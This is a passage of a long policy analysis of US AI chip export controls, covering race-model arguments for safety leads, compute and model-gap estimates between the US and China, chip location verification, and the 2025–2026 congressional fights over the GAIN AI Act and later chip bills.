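Nobody can measure the enmity between two governments, so we can't use the formula to determine whether the real controls pass this test. But the formula does imply that hostility makes AI less safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies or merging projects. Chip controls are nearly the opposite of sharing technology. However, the way people talk about the controls may raise enmity as much as the controls themselves do, and a campaign has more freedom to choose its language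 than its policy. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to a later essay by Amodei, Zvi agreed with him about export controls but objected to an aggressively adversarial framing.

As the authors acknowledge, the model gives every team the same enmity, ignores uncertainty about the outcomes and omits the process by which teams react to one another. A rival in the model also can't respond to controls by building its own chip industry. Teams can't learn safety methods from each other either, although Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's.

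For chip controls, the most important thing the model leaves out is any use for a lead other than safety. Its leader gets the same reward whether it wins narrowly or easily, so it uses the whole lead for safety. A company that earns more the further ahead it gets would not use all of its lead this way.

### Who would spend the lead on safety?

The gap in the formula is between the first team and the second. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model came third on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. The leading American developer's closest competitor was therefore another American developer, and keeping chips from China does not widen the gap between those two.

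Export controls could even increase competition among American AI companies. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on science and technology policy, lists what the United States gains from having much more compute than China. American companies can train more powerful models, try more research ideas and run their models for more users, and the country can host far more frontier AI companies than China can. The list does not include more testing, and having more frontier companies could add to the competition that controls are supposed to reduce under the safety case.

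The race model also suggests that removing one Chinese competitor from a crowded field would do little to reduce the risk. In the interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier and one Chinese company. If skill and risk-taking matter equally, every team knows every other team's capability, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 80% with four and 83% with five. Going from five teams to four therefore lowers the risk by only three percentage points, while halving the enmity among five teams lowers it to 67%. These figures are useful only as a rough comparison.

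Amodei argued that a law could restrain competing American companies. "If someone passes a law, we have to follow it," he told ChinaTalk, and so would OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. No comparable authority can bind both the United States and China. This is a good answer, but it means that a lead over China would make American companies more cautious mainly through government oversight. Chip controls might make it less risky to slow down for legally required testing, but Congress would still have to pass the law. Amodei has since written that export controls and transparency laws "preserve optionality" and that such measures "are not enough".

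A testing law may not require a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules that advocates are proposing would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that is even roughly right, America could adopt these rules and stay ahead with or without tighter chip controls. A longer lead matters more for something like Amodei's six months, but less for the mutual pause that most pause supporters want, because China would stop too.

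### What chip sales would do to the compute advantage

In October 2025 the Trump administration was considering letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newest chip. The B30A would reportedly have half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, for about half the price. Chinese companies could then have matched American computing clusters by buying twice as many chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that this would cost them only about 20% more.

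The institute also estimated how much AI compute each country would acquire in 2026. If America banned all exports and nobody smuggled anything, American companies would get 31 times as much as Chinese ones. If America allowed B30A sales, American companies would get less than four times as much. The two columns of figures below depend on whether chipmakers could make extra chips for China or would have to take them from other customers.

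| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage if supply can grow | US advantage if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31x | 31x |
| Exports banned, 4% of chips smuggled | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| Nvidia sells China the share it did before 2022 | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| Chinese companies stockpile B30As | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| All US chip companies sell to China | 1.6x | China ahead by 1.1x |

The figure of 31 compares the chips American buyers would get in 2026 with the chips Chinese companies would make. The institute expected American companies to make chips equal to 6.89 million B300s that year and Chinese companies to make the equivalent of 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three quarters of the American chips, or about 5.17 million, which is 31 times the Chinese total.

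The comparison between 31 and 4 is a little unfair to the case for sales, because it compares a perfectly enforced ban with a realistic amount of trade. The institute estimates that 276,000 B300 equivalents are smuggled into China a year, well above what it expected China to make itself. Smuggling alone cuts the advantage from 31 to below 12. On these numbers, stopping smuggling and refusing to sell the B30A would each multiply the advantage by almost three.

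The smuggling figure is rough because it depends heavily on one estimate for one year. The institute started with an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also cited that number. The institute assumed that all of the chips were H100s, Nvidia's main chip at the time, calculated that they were 4% of that year's American production, and applied the same percentage to 2026.

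Trump declined to sell the B30A and instead approved the H200, which has about half its processing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the H200 still has over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip China could buy. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of selling different quantities of H200s. Co-author Saif Khan previously worked at CSET and in the Biden White House.

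The number of chips sold matters more than whether Washington permits sales at all. Carnegie Endowment (2025), citing the Institute for Progress, reported that without restrictions China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in a year. America's advantage in installed compute would then fall from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. If the administration approved only a couple of hundred thousand chips, America would probably keep a large advantage. These ratios are lower than the 31 because they count all the chips each country has, while the 31 counts only one year's new chips.

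### How long is the lead?

Compute is only a means to better models, and the American lead in models is much shorter than one might expect from the compute figures. Most measurements of that lead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first publicly available closed model to match the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before December 3, 2026. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November. It grows every day until the next Chinese release, so its size depends on when it is measured.

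In the spring, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated from tests in five fields that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about 2 months. The choice of tests explains the difference. On a public mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a software test that the center had kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's scored 78%. The center chose its tests before seeing any results.

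Other researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do in a new situation.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap between open and closed models at about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026 on its page *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking skills this October, when the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

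| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | The same, for hacking skills only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models | 93 days |

None of these is close to two years. Amodei imagined spending a quarter of the lead on safety, which for the leads in the table would be between about three weeks and two months. That is enough for a careful round of tests, but not for six months of work on a problem found in testing. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lead could be longer, but Chinese developers may also have private models.

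### Did the controls fail?

Opponents of the controls point to how short the lead has become. DW (2026) reported that China had been up to five years behind but was now only a few months behind, and that Chinese companies had responded to the curbs by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology. On this reading, the controls led Chinese developers to use their resources more efficiently.

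The five-year figure is rough, and the more recent trend depends on who is measuring. By Raschka's method, the gap seems to have narrowed steadily, from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, and Epoch AI's average rose slightly between its two measurements.

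Even if the gap narrowed under the controls, it might have narrowed faster without them. Chinese companies repeatedly say a shortage of chips is their greatest bottleneck, according to the Institute for Progress, and they train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. DeepSeek, for example, had about 50,000 chips, Amodei told ChinaTalk, relying on an outside analyst. Some were H100s, either smuggled or bought through a shell company. Others were H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell until the government closed the loophole in 2023. He said the controls had never been likely to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but were supposed to stop it from getting a million.

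The short US lead over China could mean that export controls don't work, or that the government never enforced them properly. The evidence so far doesn't show which. Either way, the lead is shorter than the safety argument for the controls requires.

Distillation can also shrink the lead. A developer distills a model by training its own model on the other's answers, which takes much less compute than starting from scratch. DeepSeek had reportedly distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reportedly had evidence of this, but Amodei said he hadn't examined it. He thought developers could learn to detect distillation and make it harder, but expected a continuing contest, as in other areas of computer security. Interconnects was less suspicious of Moonshot's Kimi K3, crediting the company's work on data, algorithms and architecture.

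Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because a Chinese developer needs only access to the American model. Distillation can help a company catch up with the leader quickly, but it won't put the company ahead by itself. So to the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, they would slow down too if American developers did, and the Americans would lose less of their lead by pausing.

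In the long run, controls may also speed up China's own chip industry. Amodei accepted that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 has much less reason to favor the controls. The Institute for Progress thinks the effect on China's industry is small. It argues that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington sells, and that Huawei is short of chipmaking machines, not customers. According to the five estimates the institute collected, Huawei made only 1–4% as much AI compute as American companies did in 2025.

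### Do dangerous capabilities spread more slowly?

The gap of 6–7 months in hacking skills is longer than the general gap Epoch AI found in May, which is mildly encouraging. In July 2026, British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI measured the gap in practice. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

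But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the network in one of ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot had said it would publish the weights within days, after which neither the company nor any government could take the model back.

The delay was also short. According to Epoch AI, by late October 2026 GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described that month as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize, with a flood of critical vulnerabilities. A six-month delay helps if software companies use that time to fix their products first with the best models.

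American companies publish strong models too, and chip controls don't restrict that. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, 2026. Raschka estimated that Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. So if every Chinese model vanished, the best model that anyone could download would be only about three months further behind. At present, that is roughly the longest that holding back China could delay the spread of strong models.

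### How location verification works

A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fiber a signal covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is probably within about 200 kilometers of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometers away.

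A slow reply is harder to interpret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that indirect routes and congestion also cause delays, so a checker has to combine timings from several servers. A chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer unless another device can answer with the chip's key. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is near a trusted server but poor at finding a missing one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible, with relatively low precision, but expects it to take two to four years.

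Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, are more optimistic. They think the method could be ready in about a year, partly because some chips can already prove their identity, and they rate it as effective and not intrusive. However, it can't track a chip in a crate or warehouse, and many chips are diverted before anyone plugs them in. They would therefore use it as a first check, followed by video calls or visits when something looks wrong.

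Inspection visits can also fail. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they set up dummy servers with fake labels and serial numbers to show inspectors, while the real ones were already in China. A timing check would have caught this, since a dummy server can't sign a message. This is a large part of the appeal of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification.

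Checking an international agreement would be much harder. Location verification shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would pass. An agreement to limit the training of powerful models would require a way to check what the chips are computing. It would also have to cover chips made by Huawei, which an American export rule can't regulate, and China would have to accept the checks. Avellar and Grunewald claim only that export controls are a chance to test tools that a later agreement might need. That seems reasonable, though China may be less willing to trust a tool that America first used against it.

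In their model of an AI race, Armstrong and colleagues found that danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. Better tracking of compute shows each side how close the other is, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. They thought agreements could move teams away from this outcome, and verification would help. But tracking without an agreement could make the race slightly more dangerous.

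### Does the case assume that American superintelligence would be safe?

Some people who fear AI oppose chip controls altogether. They argue that the controls make sense only for someone who is confident that superintelligence built in America would turn out well, and less confident about superintelligence built in China. If neither country can control such a system, they say, it hardly matters who builds it first. They think both countries should stop, and that the controls antagonize the Chinese government, which would have to agree to do so.

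Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separated the claims behind arguments for racing. These are that AI could give a country decisive power over all others, that it would be good for the United States to have that power, that the United States could gain it soon enough, and that racing would still be its best choice after China reacts. He argued that people usually debate only the last claim and treat the others as background.

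Someone can doubt that American superintelligence would be safe and still think it would be safer if its developers had six more months, which is all the safety case for chip controls requires. The race model doesn't depend on which country is ahead, so under it a large Chinese lead would be as good for safety as a large American one. Preferring an American lead requires another reason. The simplest is that America is already ahead, so its lead is easier to widen. Amodei's reason was that he didn't think authoritarian countries would use powerful AI very well. That is a reasonable fear, but it is about who would hold power, and it would remain even if AI were perfectly controllable.

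The objection is stronger on the prospects for a deal. Amodei was skeptical of cooperation with China. He thought neither government would give up the technology without compelling evidence of danger, and said that anyone who wants a pause should first produce that evidence. If it appeared, a long lead would let America stop first without much risk. But the lead would also give America more to lose from any deal that put both countries at the same level, and China is unlikely to sign one that leaves it permanently behind. Opponents of the controls point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals only after the Soviets had roughly caught up.

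## What happened when safety groups backed the GAIN AI Act in 2025?

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and some other countries. ARI campaigned for it through the fall of 2025 with conservatives who had no particular interest in AI risk. The Senate passed it in October as part of its defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December.

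### The chip sales that provoked the bill

The Biden administration's last big chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips without a license. Most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import. Exporters could sell almost no advanced chips to China, Russia or North Korea. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it.

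Trump's officials then blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, reversed course in July, and in August licensed both the H20 and a similar AMD chip on the condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) pointed out that the law bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. It also cited press reports that BIS had held back new controls during tariff talks with Beijing. By September Nvidia was working on a more powerful chip, the B30A.

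China hawks in the Republican Party disliked the H20 deal, but few wanted to say so. Democrats tried to get Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about it, and no Republican joined them, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). Moolenaar openly opposed the sales. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, was more careful. His spokesperson said he "trusts the president's judgment".

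The bill suited Republicans in this position because it didn't mention the H20 or forbid any sale outright. Chris MacKenzie, who wrote ARI's press releases on the bill, told Axios that it was "a legislative strategy where Congress can take back some control" without opposing the president's H20 policy. The talk of serving American customers was therefore partly a way to avoid confronting Trump.

### What the bill required

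Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese company. Under the amendment that Banks and Elizabeth Warren submitted, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3714* (2025), Nvidia would first have to publish a notice with the price and quantity. American buyers would then have a right of first refusal, with at least 15 business days to claim some or all of the chips on the same terms.

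Nvidia would also have to certify three things in its license application:

- No American was waiting for the same chip or a comparable one.
- The sale would not foreseeably create such a backlog or take production capacity away from American customers.
- The Chinese buyer was not getting a better price or better terms than Americans.

BIS would have to refuse the license without the certificate. The same conditions applied to sales to other countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and to countries that host, or plan to host, those countries' military or intelligence facilities.

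The condition about backlogs was the strictest. If American companies wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, the bill would work as a ban, because Nvidia could not honestly sign the certificate. Otherwise, Nvidia could go on selling to China much as before. A nonbinding passage in the amendment went further, urging the Commerce Department to deny licenses for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

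The GAIN AI Act was oddly designed for a safety measure. It would limit China's access to chips only while American demand exceeded supply, and the chips China didn't get would go to American developers without conditions.

### The coalition

Banks surprised much of the tech world in Washington when his GAIN AI Act appeared in the Senate's defense bill, according to Punchbowl News' *Inside the Hill's chips clashes*. The Senate had released its draft of the bill on September 2. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, had included the measure in his package of amendments. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, also backed it, and Tom Cotton endorsed it the following week.

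Moolenaar filed a version for the House defense bill in September, but the House left it out. On October 30, he and Krishnamoorthi introduced a separate bill. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025) noted that they did so hours after Trump said he had discussed Nvidia's chips with Xi Jinping. A week later, Banks introduced a separate Senate bill with two more Republicans, Cotton and David McCormick, and three Democrats: Warren, Chris Coons and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer.

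Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported the measure too. The leading AI developers made no formal public statements about it. MacKenzie's explanation, in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, was that a developer that annoyed Nvidia might end up at "the back of the line" for chips. If he was right, ARI was publicly backing a measure that these developers favored but were afraid to endorse.

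ARI had welcomed the measure on the day the draft came out. It gave American buyers priority over all foreign ones, including allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025). Carson accepted this in his statement, which MacKenzie quoted as saying that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that America couldn't use. Keeping chips from Britain or Japan does nothing to slow China, so neither security nor the safety case for chip controls would justify it.

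### How ARI argued

On September 9, ARI and Oren Cass's American Compass asked Senate leaders in a letter to keep the measure, calling it "an America First pro-innovation, market-based approach" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Carson and Cass wrote that in late 2024 Nvidia's newest chips were sold out for about a year ahead, that the H20 competed with American orders for memory and packaging, and that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. They also stressed that the measure put no restrictions on allies.

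The table shows how many paragraphs of the letter, and how many sentences of three statements by Carson, use each kind of argument. "Competitiveness" covers claims that American companies need the chips, that supply is short or that America should lead. A passage can count under two headings.

| Text | Length | Competitiveness | Security | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson on the Senate draft, September 2 | 3 sentences | 3 | 1 | 0 |
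| Letter with American Compass, September 9 | 17 paragraphs | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Carson on Senate passage, October | 3 sentences | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Carson on the national security letter, October 31 | 3 sentences | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The September letter mentions security mostly in passing. It uses the phrase "national security" twice, and its third security passage is a remark that smuggling weakens American export policy. The only risk Carson and Cass named was that America might fall behind on innovation. In October, MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* quoted Carson calling it "a badge of honor to put the U.S. first".

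As House and Senate negotiators worked on the final text, ARI helped bring in people with security credentials. Pottinger, Feith and Cass signed a new letter, as did Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, and Stewart Baker, a former assistant secretary of homeland security. Carson signed as a former undersecretary of the Army, but MacKenzie still quoted Carson mainly on the need to sell chips to American labs first.

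The Center for AI Safety Action Fund used similar language. Its policy lead, Brian McGrail, told Transformer that the measure was "America First, for AI". That description was fair, and probably the one most likely to win over Republicans.

### Nvidia's "doomer" campaign

Nvidia replied on September 4 with a statement, reported by Tom's Hardware, that sales abroad "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". It accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" of trying to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan. It also called the Diffusion Rule a product of "doomer science fiction". "Doomer" is a mocking word for people who think AI might destroy humanity.

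In writing, Nvidia aimed the insult at a defunct Biden policy and left readers to connect it to the new bill. Its lobbying was more direct. The New York Times (2025) reported on September 9 that the company was portraying a Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by AI doomers. Nvidia stood to sell as much as $50 billion of AI chips to China over the next year. The newspaper reported that the campaign had shocked Republican supporters of the bill, and it traced the doomer label to effective altruism.

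James Erwin, who works on innovation policy at the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, made a similar attack from the right in *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, an opinion piece for the Daily Caller News Foundation. He compared effective altruists to hippies who wanted to disarm in the face of the Soviets. His evidence was that the movement's donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and policy fellows, that the donor Dustin Moskovitz had also given heavily to Joe Biden, and that a fellow funded by the movement had devised a Democratic senator's plan to license AI developers. He also cited effective altruists' belief that helping all of humanity matters more than helping one's neighbors.

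The money and the fellows are real, but they aren't evidence that anyone wants China to win. Erwin didn't mention the GAIN AI Act or that groups with funding from this movement were campaigning to keep chips out of China. His argument was really that oversight rules would slow American companies, and that whatever slows them helps China. That depends on how much the rules would slow them, and Astral Codex Ten's rough estimate is very little.

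Banks and Moolenaar presented their versions of the measure as America First policy, and did not defend effective altruism or discuss whether AI was dangerous. Banks went on Steve Bannon's podcast and called his an "America First amendment". He said in a statement that it "helps America beat China in the artificial intelligence race" and wouldn't restrict sales to allies (reposted in Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders*, 2025). Moolenaar called his version "an America First Chip Policy" (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill aims to protect America's leadership in AI chips*). The measure does not seem to have lost any of its known sponsors over the doomer label, perhaps because the label was so implausible for Banks.

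### Was there a shortage?

The campaign's main factual claim was that chips were scarce. ARI's best evidence came from Huang, who had told investors in August that "everything's sold out", including the H100 and H200. Nvidia later said he had been talking about chips rented out by cloud companies, not Nvidia's supply of new ones. The analyst Paul Triolo thought the long waits might be normal for such complicated products.

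Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the shortage a nonexistent problem. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, he quoted Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. But Gregory Allen, also at CSIS, told Transformer that Nvidia had had more willing customers than chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer. McGrail said the H20 is made with the same components and in the same factories as Nvidia's better chips, so Nvidia could make more of those for Americans instead.

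Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) offered better evidence against a chip shortage. In October, the chief executive of Amazon and the chief financial officer of Microsoft, two companies that supported the bill, had told investors that a lack of power was holding them back. Microsoft's chief financial officer said the company had been short of space or power, not chips, for several years.

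ARI had an answer to this. Carson and Cass wrote that if chips weren't scarce, Nvidia could easily meet American demand and then sell to China as it pleased. That is a good reply to Nvidia, which could hardly claim both that there was no shortage and that the bill would ruin its business. But it also means that without a shortage the bill would keep few chips out of China, and a safety group presumably wanted it to keep out many.

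### Other objections, and the November rewrite

Howell complained more broadly that the measure had moved from security into industrial policy, since it would ration weaker chips that the government had already decided China could have. The free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity made the point more sharply, calling the measure "protectionism dressed up as national security" in *GAIN or Lose act*.

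ARI was poorly placed to answer this because its letter mostly made a commercial case for giving American companies priority, which left it more open to the charge of protectionism. To argue from security, ARI would have had to explain what China might do with H20s that justified withholding them. Some of its allies made that argument, including Krishnamoorthi, who talked about the Chinese military and human rights abuses.

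Other objections were about how the bill would work. Brookings argued that a Chinese buyer who knew an American could take over the deal at the last minute would offer less, and that publishing the terms would help Nvidia's foreign competitors. It also thought regulators could too easily second-guess a company's honest forecast that a sale would cause no backlog. Howell worried about paperwork and quoted David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, calling bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei".

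Americans for Prosperity, citing the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the measure would restrict chips for gaming consoles and extend controls to more than 140 countries. This had some basis, because exporters would have needed a license for most countries outside three lists of partners. The rule giving American buyers priority applied only to countries of concern, so ARI's assurance about allies was correct about that rule but a little too simple about licensing.

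In November, Banks introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), that met several of these complaints. It required licenses only for buyers located or headquartered in countries of concern, and it excluded chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centers. Sellers would still have to give public notice, but they could leave out customers' names, prices and contract terms, and they could judge future backlogs by what they knew at the time. These changes weakened the objections about scope and secrecy but did not remove the one about price, since an American buyer could still take the chips.

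Although the bill began as a restriction on chip exports, Banks also added a provision that made some exports easier for the big cloud companies. A "trusted" American company could ship chips to its own data centers in most foreign countries without the usual license if it met security standards, kept most of its computing power in the United States and had little Chinese ownership. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Amazon and Microsoft liked the revisions.

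The remaining objection, made by Americans for Prosperity, was that foreign sales pay for the next generation of research. Designing a chip costs billions, while making one more costs comparatively little. The group cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export restrictions on Chinese customers cut their American suppliers' share prices by an average of 2.5%, and an estimate that firms affected by controls increased their patenting in related technologies by 65%. These are reasonable worries about chip controls in general, but they have less force against this bill, because Nvidia could still sell China any chips that Americans didn't want, and would sell the rest to Americans.

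### How the bill died

Sacks had been asking Senate Republicans since September to remove the measure. He thought America would win if the world, including China, depended on its chips, and that refusing to sell would give the market to Huawei. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration also feared that the measure would conflict with its recent chip deals. Sacks and ARI both said they wanted American dominance in AI, but they disagreed about whether selling chips to China would help.

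The Senate kept the GAIN AI Act in its defense bill anyway and passed the bill on October 9. Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, announced the act's passage that day. She said in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that it would stop small businesses and startups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". The vote was 77–20, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, but senators were voting on the whole defense bill, so the margin doesn't show how many of them wanted the act.

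After that, opponents needed only to persuade the negotiators, since the House bill had no such provision. In November Axios reported that the White House's legislative office had joined Sacks's effort and that officials were calling key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Huang visited the Capitol on December 3. That week Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) quoted a source who said that "maybe GAIN is dead" but that there was still hope for a bill to limit American investment in Chinese technology. Congress was apparently still willing to be tough on China in ways that didn't threaten Nvidia's sales.

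Lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by TTNews, called this a major win for Nvidia over "China hawks and AI safety advocates". Trump signed the bill on December 18, according to Wilson's *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

The same month, Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a far better chip than the H20. The government's share rose from 15% to 25%. To collect it, the administration planned to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review and charge a tariff when they entered, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The coalition cared most about which chips China could buy, and on that measure it ended the year worse off than it began.

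### What the groups gained and lost

ARI came out of the campaign with better connections. It had joined American Compass on one letter and some of the best-known hawks from the Trump and Biden administrations on another. The hawks kept pushing for export controls. The day after Trump signed the defense bill, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales. Banks was still promoting his own bill in March 2026. That June, FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) announced a letter from more than 20 experts and advocates about the next defense bill.

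It is hard to know how much of this ARI caused. Banks was already a leading China hawk, and Microsoft and Amazon had far more influence than any safety group. Nothing public shows that ARI wrote the measure or persuaded any senator to support it. The Senate might well have passed it without ARI's help.

The access also looks narrow. Banks's office would not publicly criticize Trump over the H20, even though chip sales to China were Banks's own issue. A safety group had little reason to expect him to someday defy the White House to require testing of American AI models.

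Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quoted Carson at length and described ARI as "a lobbying group for the AI industry". The description was wrong, but a reader who knew only Carson's statements on the bill could easily have believed it. Meanwhile, Nvidia was telling Republicans that the bill's supporters were doomers. The groups had argued almost entirely from American competitiveness, which did not protect them from that charge and may have made it easier to suggest that they were hiding their real motives.

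Some of the safety groups' new opponents would have opposed them eventually. Erwin's main target was regulation of AI developers, and Americans for Prosperity dislikes regulation generally. But Nvidia sells chips to developers, and a law requiring developers to test their models would probably cost it little. By campaigning on chips, the groups gave Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, a reason to discredit them when it might otherwise have ignored them.

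## How did three chip bills reach the 2026 defense bill?

In December 2025, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. A year later, three other chip bills were close to becoming law as part of the next one. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by foreign companies. By December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three but had not released the final text.

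### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would have Congress review sales of powerful AI chips to other countries before they go through, much as it reviews large sales of American weapons. The bill sets two thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Exporters would need a license for chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the upper one to countries of concern.

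The upper tier covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license for less advanced chips such as the H200. Congress could then stop the sale with a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. The review would therefore mostly give opponents a month's warning and a chance to embarrass the administration.

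Commerce would also have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply, break the rules on who may use the chips or give unauthorized parties remote access to them. The supply condition comes from the failed GAIN AI Act. Jim Banks, who sponsored both bills in the Senate, has also argued that the administration put GAIN's core principles into its January 2026 rule on the H200 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

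House members wanted to ban Blackwell sales for two years, but senators cut the ban to 18 months, so if it started in December 2026, it would end in mid-2028. The administration already forbids these sales, but the ban would stop Trump from changing his mind and allowing them, as he did with the H20.

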